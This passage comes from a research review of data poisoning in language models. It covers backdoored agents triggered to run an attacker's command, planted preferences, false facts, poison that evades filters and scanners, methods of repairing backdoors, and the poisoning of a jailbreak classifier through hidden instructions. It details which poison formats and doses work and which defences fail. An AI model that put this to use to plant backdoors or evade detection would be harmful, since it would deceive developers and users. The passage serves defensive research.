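The last column is higher because a model's output is partly random, so a behaviour that is unlikely on one attempt may still occur over many. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^32. A *p* of 10.9% would give about 98%. The measured figure was 51.9%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain prompts and training runs. The three runs at that size ranged from 24% to 84%.

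The paper leads with the higher figures because an attacker needs only one success and a widely used agent may meet the trigger many times. The single-attempt figure is closer to the risk to one user making one request. At 4 billion weights and with the ordinary trigger, that figure was about one in two.

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the 4-billion-weight model with the ordinary trigger, the rate over 32 attempts rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after training on example answers, then stayed at about that level through the two remaining stages. The rate probably rose because the model had to learn how to respond as an agent before it could carry out the planted action.

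Poisoned documents that stated the false rule in ordinary prose worked much better than those that imitated conversations with an agent. After post-training, the 4-billion-weight model scored 92.7% with the prose version and the ordinary trigger, against 3.2% with the imitation conversations. The paper suggests that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of response more easily than a learned belief. The prose version is also harder to filter out.

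The poisoned agents ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger, and clean models never ran it. After pretraining, the poisoned and clean 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5% and 58.3% on general tests, so neither these tests nor ordinary use would be likely to reveal such a backdoor.

The dose, however, was about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When the researchers lowered it for the 4-billion-weight model with the rare trigger, the rate over 32 attempts fell from 20.0% to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the slight rise at the lowest dose is probably noise.

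### Planted preferences and instruction tuning

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) taught models to favour one company over a rival without needing a trigger. They used three pairs of companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on about 40 tokens of web text per weight. Poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. For each pair of companies, it consisted of 40 short questions and answers, repeated to reach the chosen share.

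The researchers tested each model on 20 new questions for each pair, checking whether it gave a higher probability to an answer praising the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models preferred the attacker's company slightly more than half the time. The table shows how far 0.1% poison raised that figure, before and after instruction tuning, which trained the models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour.

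| Weights | Rise before tuning (percentage points) | Rise after tuning (percentage points) | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before tuning, all five models had picked up the preference about equally. Tuning then removed most of it, and more from the larger models. At the two largest sizes, a rise of one to three points would be hard to notice in use, but it could still matter to a company if millions of people asked the question.

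The same thing happened at the lowest dose, though less clearly. The 65-million-weight model kept 1.8 of its 3.0 points, and the 1.3-billion-weight model kept 2.3 of its 11.2. The larger model lost a larger share of the effect but still kept slightly more points than the smaller one.

Graf and colleagues also tried formats that are harder to filter out. Without labels marking the question and the answer, the poison worked almost as well before tuning (a rise of 18.2 points at 1.3 billion weights), but the effect disappeared at that size after tuning. These figures assume that the poisoned text has already got from a web page into the training collection, and don't measure how likely that is.

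### False facts and the decisions that use them

A model that has learned that the bridge can bear 40 tonnes may give that figure when asked for the limit but still choose a sensible route for a 30-tonne lorry, or do the reverse. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured both kinds of output in the same models in *Misinformation Without Triggers*.

Researchers further trained eight existing models on statements about capital cities. In the poisoned version, 1,000 added statements per country named a false capital, such as Berlin for France. A control model received the same number of true statements in the same positions. When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

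The decision test was a guessing game with eight cards, which named the country's true capital, the false one and six other cities. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital was among four of the cities. A fixed rule then picked the card that best fit the answers, so any change in the choice had to come from the model's answers.

The poisoned models' answers led to the false capital more often than the control models' did, but only by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The gap was small partly because Paris and Berlin differ on only four of the game's seven questions. The rule can correct one wrong answer, so Berlin will usually win only if three of those four answers favour it. The effect was also weak in the individual answers. The smallest poisoned model had learned to complete a sentence about the capital more thoroughly than it had learned to use the fact.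 On one question that separated the two cities, it favoured Berlin's side 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models.

Counting only how often a model chooses the false capital understates the harm. Google's Gemma-2-9B chose it only 10.3 percentage points more often, but its accuracy fell by 26.4 points, from 88.1% to 61.7%. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match may be a third city.

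A poisoned model could answer the direct question correctly and still choose the false capital in a game. At half the dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which poisoning changed a correct choice to the false capital. In those cases, the false statements had almost eliminated the model's preference for the true capital without changing its direct answer.

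The doses were very high. At the full dose, false statements made up about 35% of the training text for the small models for which Tian and Rizoiu give the figure. No outsider could poison that much of a pretraining dataset, so the experiment is much more informative about the effects of a learned falsehood than about how many pages it takes to teach one.

A second experiment used a lower dose and real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on text of which 1.76% came from the false posts. Claims of arson arrests then appeared in 15 of its 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on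 corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to undo the damage to the capital-city models. More training on text that left out the affected countries did not help, and the number of prompts on which a model began its answer with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers, with models preferring the right city in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But in the runs where false statements had replaced the true ones, accuracy in the game after this training was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models that received the same corrective training scored 88.4%. Models kept most of their accuracy when the false statements had only been added beside true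 ones.

That result comes from three runs of a single small model, so it may not be typical. If it holds more widely, a developer who tested the repair by asking for the capital would wrongly conclude that the model had recovered.

### Does the number or the share matter?

The evidence is strong that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data more than twentyfold across their pretrained models without changing the result. Model size and dataset size grew together, so the larger models might have offset the dilution by learning more from each document. The tests with half and double the usual data help rule this out, as do the fine-tuning tests, which kept the model the same while the clean data grew a hundredfold.

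Graf and colleagues set their doses as shares of the training data, but their results before instruction tuning also fit the amount of poison better than its share. At 0.001% poison, the rise in preference grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which would be odd if only the share mattered. Multiplying the share by the size of each training set gives somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens for both the 65-million-weight model at 0.01% and the 709-million-weight model at 0.001%. Their preferences rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison each, the rises were 18.6 and 17.6. This comparison is a calculation from published figures, not a test that Graf and colleagues ran, and it has the same weakness, since the larger model also had the larger training set.

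The agent experiments are harder to fit to either view. In five additional runs with only 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never appeared after post-training. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the backdoor rate over 32 attempts was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, while the share of poison fell from 0.07% in the smallest to 0.01% in the largest. Neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents predicts that pattern. Chance might explain it, because each figure comes from one run, and three runs of the largest model at the full dose gave rates from 3.8% to 20.0%.

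Adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a certain first name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on only these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned the name and on none that didn't. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

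Their explanation is that the clean examples provide a contrast. The name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so those lists don't show which of them goes with German. The model tends to link the trait to the task, and the trait then doesn't appear when someone asks for a short story. Clean lists rule out the task as the cause, which leaves the name. Clean data unrelated to the task did not produce the effect by itself, and the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

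This may also be relevant to the Llama experiments, where Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and was refused. Those refusals could have sharpened the backdoor, although nobody has tested this.

The share is a more natural measure when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on text with a known share of corrupted tokens and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose. The damage roughly followed

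damage = *C* × (share of poison)^*a*,

where *C* and *a* changed with the size of the model and the stage of training. The value of *a* is surprising. A fully trained model sits at the bottom of a smooth valley, where a small step sideways raises the error by the square of the step's length. If the step is proportional to the share of poison, *a* should be 2, so doubling the poison would quadruple the damage. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, and prove that this requires some break in the smoothness. They propose that it comes from rare but informative examples, which a learner can't use fully without also giving more influence to poison.

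The clean and poisoned models trained on equal amounts of text, so the number and share of poisoned tokens rose together, and the experiment can't show which causes the damage. Not every targeted attack depends on the number, since the success of one called Phantom Transfer depends on the share.

The experiments probably disagree partly because they planted different kinds of behaviour, though no experiment has compared the kinds directly. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so nearly every document with the trigger is poisoned, however large the collection is, and almost nothing in the clean text contradicts the backdoor. At the other extreme, every clean document helps to maintain the model's general quality, which counteracts poison meant to lower it.

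A false fact should fall in between, with the outcome depending on how much true text covers the same subject. The capital-city experiment weakly supports this. The small models' training text also contained 465 true statements about each affected country. With 500 false statements against them, the models still preferred the true capital in almost half the cases, and with 1,000 they never did. However, the extra false statements could have had the same effect without true ones to compete with. If the idea is right, obscure facts are the easiest to falsify. A few dozen pages might outnumber everything else on the web about a small bridge, but would make little difference to what a model learns about the height of Everest.

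Graf and colleagues' results count somewhat against it. A larger collection presumably contains more honest comparisons of Boeing and Airbus, which should have diluted the planted preference but had no obvious effect.

### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

In the agent experiments, larger models were far more likely to show the backdoor after clean post-training, but in the experiments on company preferences they kept less of what they had learned. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that backdoors also persisted more in larger models, though they inserted the backdoors through fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

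The kind of behaviour may again explain the difference. Clean post-training contains no triggers, so it may leave a backdoor almost untouched while changing how the model answers ordinary questions, including which company is better. A larger model might learn more from the same clean examples and so lose more of the preference. It might also be better at retaining a rare association that never appears in the clean examples, which is how the agent paper explains its own result.

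Other evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The agent researchers planted the same behaviour in the same 4-billion-weight model in several ways, and its rate after post-training ranged from 0% to 92.7% depending on the trigger and the style of the documents. The false capitals had no trigger but survived further training that didn't mention them. Souly and colleagues' German backdoor had a trigger, but a small number of examples that directly contradicted the backdoor weakened it. Whether clean training covers the planted behaviour may therefore matter more than whether the behaviour has a trigger.

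Apart from behaviour, the two sets of experiments also differ in model size, training data and measurement. The agent models had 0.6 to 4 billion weights and the preference models 65 million to 1.3 billion, so the ranges barely overlap. The agents learned from about 500,000 varied documents, and the preference models from 40 short texts per pair of companies, repeated many times. What models learn from varied documents might carry over better to new situations. Graf and colleagues report how much of an earlier effect remained, while the agent results include only the final success rate, which could rise with size simply because larger models are better at acting as agents.

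A direct test would plant a preference and a backdoor in the same models, at several sizes, with equally varied documents and identical post-training. Until someone runs this test, there is little basis for predicting what planted behavior the largest commercial models would keep after post-training. The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights and was not put through post-training.

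## Experiments on filtering poison and repairing poisoned models

Poison is easiest to remove before training, when a developer can delete the document that contains it. After training, someone has to discover that the model has learned something harmful and then change its weights without damaging the rest of what it has learned.

### Checking data before training

A provenance record shows where each document came from and when the developer collected it. If the bridge page proves false, the developer can use the record to find everything else from the same site and every model trained on the page. The record doesn't show that the page is false, so someone needs another reason to suspect it.

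Deduplication deletes copies and near-copies. It would probably have removed many of the texts that planted company preferences, because Graf and colleagues repeated the same 40 short texts many times. It would have done less against the agent backdoor, because its 500,000 documents varied.

Other filters examine the content of each example. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) first tested two of them on known attacks. One of them, a word-frequency check, compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a trusted dataset, then removes examples containing words that are abnormally common in the suspect data. It caught every example containing an unusual trigger word and removed no clean ones. However, it missed every example in a dataset that plants a trait in a model through answers about one country's dishes, even when the researchers tuned it to that poison.

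The second filter was a judge, a language model that reads the examples and removes suspicious ones. It also caught every example with the trigger word, but removed 6% of the others. When the researchers told the judge how an attack worked, it caught all the examples about food. It also made no mistakes in separating 1,035 answers containing a hidden code from 1,035 ordinary ones.

### A planted preference that survived filtering

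The same filters failed against Draganov and colleagues' own attack. They gave a "teacher" model a hidden bias towards a person, country or religion and had it write short answers to ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instruction examples. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the favoured subject. The remaining examples looked like data for training a model to answer briefly. One defines an API, a standard way for programs to exchange data, as "a software intermediary".

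The researchers trained four main student models on this data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. To measure the planted preference, they asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite thing in a given category and counted how often it named the teacher's favourite. Students trained on clean data almost never named it, while most of the poisoned students often did, even when a different company had made the teacher.

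Neither the word-frequency check nor the judge caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers described the attack to the judge in full. The two filters also removed 3.6% and 7.8% of the clean data, so they did little better than deleting examples at random.

Draganov and colleagues also had another model paraphrase every answer, which should destroy any signal that depends on exact wording. Four further defences turned each example into an embedding and looked for outliers, in the form of a separate cluster, an unusual direction of variation, or points far from the rest. Finally, the researchers trained a classifier on samples of the poison itself, an advantage no real defender would have. The table gives the share of GPT-4.1 Mini's answers that named the target after each defence.

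| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, tuned to the poison | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Four outlier searches (lowest to highest) | 50–72% | 64–82% | 49–76% | 30–36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

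Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so differences of about ten points may be due to chance. Paraphrasing had a larger effect than that, cutting the rate by at least half for three of the four targets, although Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. It helped less on the larger GPT-4.1, where the share of answers mentioning Reagan fell from 80% to 60%.

The paper counts 11 failed defences, but one of them is the random-removal control, and two pairs are weaker and stronger versions of the same filter. The outlier tests may also understate what such methods can do, because Draganov and colleagues applied two of the four, activation clustering and spectral signatures, to embeddings from a separate, general-purpose model. Both methods were designed to analyse the internal activity of the poisoned model.

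The main datasets were also wholly poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the share of poison rather than the amount, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. An attacker could reach such a share by publishing an entire fine-tuning dataset or by controlling the model that a developer uses to generate one, but not by posting a few hundred web pages.

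The attack's effect also varied in ways nobody can yet predict. In three more student models, the rate ranged from 6% to 96% depending on the model and the target. A backdoor version, with half the data poisoned, made models favour Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a plain-language account by the same team, reports that the reverse pairing failed.

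Draganov and colleagues suspect that, during pretraining, models from different companies learn similar associations between subjects and subtle habits of wording. If so, no single example is harmful, and a filter that judges examples one at a time would find nothing harmful to remove. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for broader misbehaviour in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, where training data that passed a safety screen still made a model misaligned.

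### Data that is harmless only by itself

A developer who distrusts filters could instead train a trial model on a suspect dataset and see how it behaves. This can fail, however. The German backdoor appeared only after the poisoned lists were diluted, so a trial run on those lists alone would not have revealed it.

Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in less artificial data. They used examples in which an assistant cheats on the scoring of small tasks, each with an instruction that permits cheating. Developers add such instructions in the hope that the model will link bad behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. When that instruction was present, a model trained only on the cheating examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions, compared with 4.3% before training. After training on a mixture with 80% clean examples, the figure was 15.7%. Under an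 ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so a tester would have needed both this mixture and the instruction permitting cheating to notice the increase.

The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. The researchers put a white patch on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. With 500 of these in the training data, the classifier read 9.8% of patched pictures of other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the rate to 60.5%.

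When Clarke and colleagues deleted the users' names, the feature that set the poisoned lists apart, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest that developers who combine data from several sources should first standardise templates and remove tags that reveal an example's source. They have not tested this as a general defence, and it would be hard to apply when the identifying feature is a subject or a writing style. The language models had only 4 and 8 billion weights, and nobody has looked for the effect in pretraining.

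### Questioning the finished model

If poison gets through, an auditor can still look for its effects. Draganov and colleagues asked a model poisoned to like Reagan direct questions about its preferences, and a second model judged whether something was wrong with the answers. The second model flagged every evaluation of the poisoned model, but also 30% of evaluations of a clean one. If one model in 100 were poisoned and those rates held for each model, an auditor checking 1,000 models would get 10 correct flags and 297 false ones.

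Petri, a tool in which one language model interrogates another at length, gave the poisoned and clean models nearly the same scores. Having the model complete an opening such as "My loyalty is to" gave mixed results. This method and direct questioning were much less effective on the backdoored models.

*From Poisoned to Aware* uses rewards to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger, so the auditor doesn't have to guess it.

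### Looking inside the model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to produce text resembling its training data, using 510 different settings for how it chooses words. It then collects recurring fragments and tests each one as a possible trigger.

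The test combines three signals of a real trigger. The parts of the trigger interact strongly with one another but little with the rest of the prompt. The output becomes more predictable, because the model has switched to a narrow planted behaviour. The output also differs sharply from what the model writes without the trigger. The scanner need not find the exact trigger, since parts of it often set off the behaviour too.

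One aim of Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) is a low false-alarm rate. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Because the clean sample is small, this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code. According to the same paper, the scanner may miss triggers that vary with context.

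*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides some evidence for that warning. The researchers planted a backdoor that responds to prompts showing an obsession with a fictional series, then drew 512 unprompted pieces of text from the model. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This was a weaker search than Microsoft's, which prompts the model to encourage it to repeat training examples. Still, a backdoor triggered by a broad topic has no fixed string for the scanner to recover.

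*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that a defender who does not know the attacker's aim will face many false alarms, because models have many harmless conditional behaviours. For example, a request to respond in Spanish changes the output abruptly, as a backdoor trigger does. The 13 clean models are some evidence against this argument, at least for backdoors with a crude fixed output.

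Other detectors monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers trained on models' internal activity to distinguish normal behaviour from the start of planted behaviour. They scored above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. However, the models came from a controlled experiment, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could train a backdoor to evade it.

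Finding the internal features that respond to a trigger does not always show how to remove it. In models with 1 and 8 billion weights, *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified features that detected a language-switching trigger almost perfectly, but some of them had no control over the switch. Suppressing other features stopped the switching.

### Going back to a clean version

Restoring a copy of the model saved before the poisoning removes the poison completely, but also removes everything else the model learned afterwards. If the poison was in a fine-tuning dataset, this may mean losing a few days' work.

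Rollback is much less useful for pretraining. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training data, the model will reach the first one, on average, when training is 0.4% complete, so the last fully clean saved copy will be almost untrained. A copy saved 40% of the way through would have processed about 100 of the poisoned documents, which was too few to plant the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The developer would still have to find the remaining poison and then repeat the other 60% of training.

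Retraining without the poisoned data also depends on finding enough of it. In experiments on image classifiers, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that retraining did not remove the damage from manipulating 1% of the data, even when the developer had identified 80% of the manipulated examples. This would be expected if a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples in the training data. If an attacker plants 2,000 documents and the developer finds 1,600, the remaining 400 are more than Souly and colleagues needed to create a backdoor.

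Developers can look for poisoned training examples by working backwards from a wrong answer. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* estimates how strongly each training example contributed to that answer, then alters the input slightly, for example by transforming the image. This breaks the link to poisoned examples much more consistently than the link to clean ones, so the developer can tell which examples to leave out when retraining. The method worked against three attacks on image models, but it requires someone to have already found an input that the model gets wrong.

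### Unlearning without retraining

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight approximate unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models, and gave each method every poisoned example to unlearn. None undid all the attacks, and a method that worked on one task could fail on another. Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that the methods offered limited benefit over retraining.

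One of their tests does not depend on visible misbehaviour. They added random noise to some training images and kept a record of it. The noise hardly affected the model's accuracy, but it left a faint statistical trace in how the model responded to those images. If the trace remains after unlearning, the data still influences the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on loose uses of the term "machine unlearning", treats poisoning as an especially informative test because a model can stop reproducing a text while keeping the behaviour it learned from it.

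*MUBox* (2025) reported better results for image backdoors. When the developer had identified the poison, all but five of the methods tested neutralised the backdoor and kept accuracy high. Results for other attacks varied. The two studies may differ because a visible trigger is easier to unlearn than a diffuse change, such as a general loss of accuracy, but this is only a guess, since they also used different methods and attacks.

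Developers rarely identify all the poisoned data. Selective synaptic dampening weakens the weights that matter much more to the known poison than to the rest of the data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that this method removed a simple image backdoor when only 10% of the poison was known. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

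A common alternative, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. It makes the planted answer less likely when the trigger is present, but nothing in it makes the correct answer more likely. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, show how this can move a backdoor instead of removing it. A classifier gives each possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. For each answer *k* other than the planted one, a step of gradient ascent changes the score by

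change in score = *η* × *p*(*k*),

where *η* is the size of the step and *p*(*k*) is the answer's current probability.

Suppose that with the trigger present, a model assigns a probability of 90% to 40 tonnes, 7% to 25 tonnes and 3% to the true limit of 14 tonnes. A repair step lowers the score for 40 but raises the score for 25 more than twice as much as the score for 14. The repaired model may then answer 25, and a test that counts only answers of "40" would show complete success.

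Chapagain and colleagues instead show the model each input with and without the trigger and train it to respond identically to both. Further terms in the training objective preserve the model's accuracy on clean data and keep its weights close to their starting values. The objective therefore does not reward switching to a different wrong answer. The defender must know the trigger or have reconstructed it, and the method is not guaranteed to work on triggers outside the set used in training.

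Gradient ascent can also do wider damage. *BackFlush* (2026) found that it degraded a language model's weights indiscriminately, so the paper used a gentler adjustment instead.

### Comparing repairs on the same models

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. They took two models with about 4 billion weights each, Google's Gemma-3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and planted six backdoors in separate copies of each model. Each backdoor combined one of three behaviours (insulting the user, refusing a harmless request or inserting a secret key into code) with one of two kinds of trigger.

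Kim and colleagues then tried five repairs. Clean fine-tuning trains the model on ordinary examples. A second version inserts the trigger into the same examples but keeps the normal answers. CROW fine-tunes the model while discouraging abrupt changes between successive layers. BD-VAX plants new backdoors in copies of the model, compares the weights to find suspicious components, suppresses them and fine-tunes the result. Their own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly. Each cell gives the average for Gemma, then for Qwen.

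| Repair | Trigger known? | Attack success rate | Change in ability | Change in harmful answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% / 99.1% | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3% / 65.4% | +0.8% / +2.0% | +1.4 / −2.4 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger | Yes | 29.4% / 29.6% | +0.7% / +1.9% | +6.0 / +3.4 |
| CROW | No | 5.0% / 63.3% | −14.8% / −4.5% | +19.8 / +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% / 27.8% | +1.6% / +3.9% | +6.5 / +1.4 |
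| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% / 5.0% | −0.5% / −0.7% | +4.0 / −3.7 |

Results varied widely between backdoors, which the averages don't show. Fine-tuning with the trigger almost eliminated the insults and refusals, but the backdoor in code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The training examples were general instructions, so the model may have learned to ignore the trigger only when given instructions of that kind. If that is right, a developer would need to know what the backdoor does as well as what triggers it.

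NEEDLE compares the model's average internal activity with and without the trigger. The difference gives a direction in the space of possible activity, and NEEDLE then edits the affected layers so that they can't write anything along it. In both models, this direction overlapped with directions involved in refusing dangerous requests. In one test on Gemma, removing it without further precautions raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 points. NEEDLE protects four refusal directions during the edit, which reduced the rise to 5.8 points. NEEDLE was least effective against backdoors that cause refusals, where up to 15.5% of attacks still succeeded.

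The repairs that did not require knowing the trigger were unreliable. CROW came close to removing the backdoors from Gemma but reduced the model's measured ability by about a seventh, and in Qwen it left nearly two-thirds of attacks working. Adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them, can be counterproductive. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues found that it made backdoors harder to detect.

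A more promising idea is to use a known backdoor to remove unknown ones. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models, each with up to eight backdoors. They trained a model to ignore one trigger by inserting it into ordinary text and keeping the normal continuation. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the text to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Removing backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case also suppressed the French one, but training on text without triggers did not.

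A defender could therefore plant a backdoor deliberately and then remove it, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's backdoor. Bouger and colleagues found that this works best when the two removals change the model's internal activity in similar ways. Backdoors that produce a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of others. Each planted trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, so the results do not show whether removing one would affect a very different kind of trigger.

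### Which repairs could run without a person

A script could carry out every repair described here. People are needed mainly to supply the information a repair starts from, such as a list of poisoned documents, a trigger or an answer known to be wrong.

Software could supply some of that information for simple backdoors. An automatic system could scan each new model, pass any trigger it recovered to a method such as NEEDLE, and test the result before release. Kim and colleagues present NEEDLE as a complement to methods that recover triggers, but tested it only with known triggers. The system would have missed 5 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors in Microsoft's test, and it would not address a planted preference that has no trigger.

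Automatic rollback is even simpler if a failed test can trigger it and a clean copy exists. But a test like the direct questioning in *Phantom Transfer* would trigger a rollback in nearly a third of checks on healthy models.

Clean fine-tuning, CROW, BD-VAX and the removal of a deliberately planted backdoor can all be used without any warning that a model is poisoned. A developer could routinely apply one of them to every model, which would fix some undetected failures. The developer would not know whether a model had contained a backdoor or whether it was gone, and judging by the figures above, the backdoor would often remain.

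Some companies already run a defence that updates itself. In one such system, Rapid Response, a classifier blocks jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules). When a new kind gets through, another language model writes variations on it and the classifier trains on them. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic uses this approach in its safeguards. They show that an attacker can poison the classifier by submitting jailbreaks that contain hidden instructions for the model writing the variations.

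About 18 such submissions could make up 1% of a training set of 6,000 examples, which was enough to make the classifier block harmless questions of a chosen type. It wrongly blocked every multiple-choice question in one test and 98% of questions about professional law in another, while false alarms on subjects the attacker had not targeted averaged 4.7%. A different version of the attack made the classifier miss up to 96% of harmful prompts that mentioned a chosen theme, including kinds of jailbreak it had just trained on.

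The submissions passed an automatic check because each one still contained a working jailbreak. A person reading the generated variations might have noticed harmless questions labelled as attacks, but then the system would have needed human help to update itself.

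## Controlled tests of false and misleading statements in prompts

The basic test of misleading input starts with questions that a model answers correctly without help. Researchers add misleading text to each prompt and count the answers that change. They start with correct answers because a model that answers "40 tonnes" after reading a page with a false weight limit for a bridge might have given the wrong limit even without the page.

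### True facts about the wrong case

A page can mislead without containing anything false, for example by correctly giving the weight limit of another bridge with the same name, or the limit that applied ten years ago. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares such true but inapplicable text with false text, using 959 multiple-choice questions. Some questions ask for a US state's minimum wage on a certain date. The inapplicable text correctly gives the wage for another year or state, while the false text gives that same figure for the state and date in the question, so both support the same wrong answer. The model can also choose "insufficient information".

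Wang and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The table shows how often each model switched from the right answer to the planted error.

| Model | True but inapplicable text | False but applicable text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.30% | 63.66% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.40% | 70.93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.61% | 85.35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.07% | 77.75% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.40% | 77.94% |
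| OLMo-2-13B | 72.79% | 76.67% |
| Average | 29.26% | 75.38% |

OLMo-2-13B followed inapplicable text (facts about the wrong case) almost as often as false text. Excluding this model lowers the average for inapplicable text to 20.55%, which better represents the other five models, but barely changes the average for false text.

When Wang and colleagues asked the models separately whether each text applied to the question, the models identified only 62% of the inapplicable texts, although each text stated its own date, place or subject. On questions where a model had correctly judged the text inapplicable, it still chose the planted error 20% of the time on average, and OLMo-2-13B did so 62% of the time.

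Lucky guesses inflate all these rates, because a model that guessed right has no knowledge for the text to override. From a subset of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues kept only those that a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders. The rate for inapplicable text fell from 27.67% to 18.39%, and the rate for false text from 71.10% to 55.27%.

Adding a text with the correct answer cut the errors caused by inapplicable text to 0.91%. Errors caused by false text fell only to 21.01%, since the model then had two contradictory texts. Models chose the planted error 3.91% of the time when the correct text came first and 38.10% of the time when the false text came first. The first text was also the one nearest the question in these prompts, so a system that puts the question after the retrieved pages might behave differently.

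### Hedged hints on checkable questions

Chen and Liu (2026), in *SemVerBench*, found a much weaker effect when models had to decide whether a version of a software package meets a stated requirement, a task they can work out from written rules. In one packaging system, for example, a requirement for a version above 1 means 2.0.0 or later, so it rules out version 1.0.5. Chen and Liu took 61 of the questions that models most often got wrong and added a hint worded as a tentative opinion ("I think the answer is..."). The table shows each model's accuracy without a hint and how many percentage points each kind of hint added or removed.

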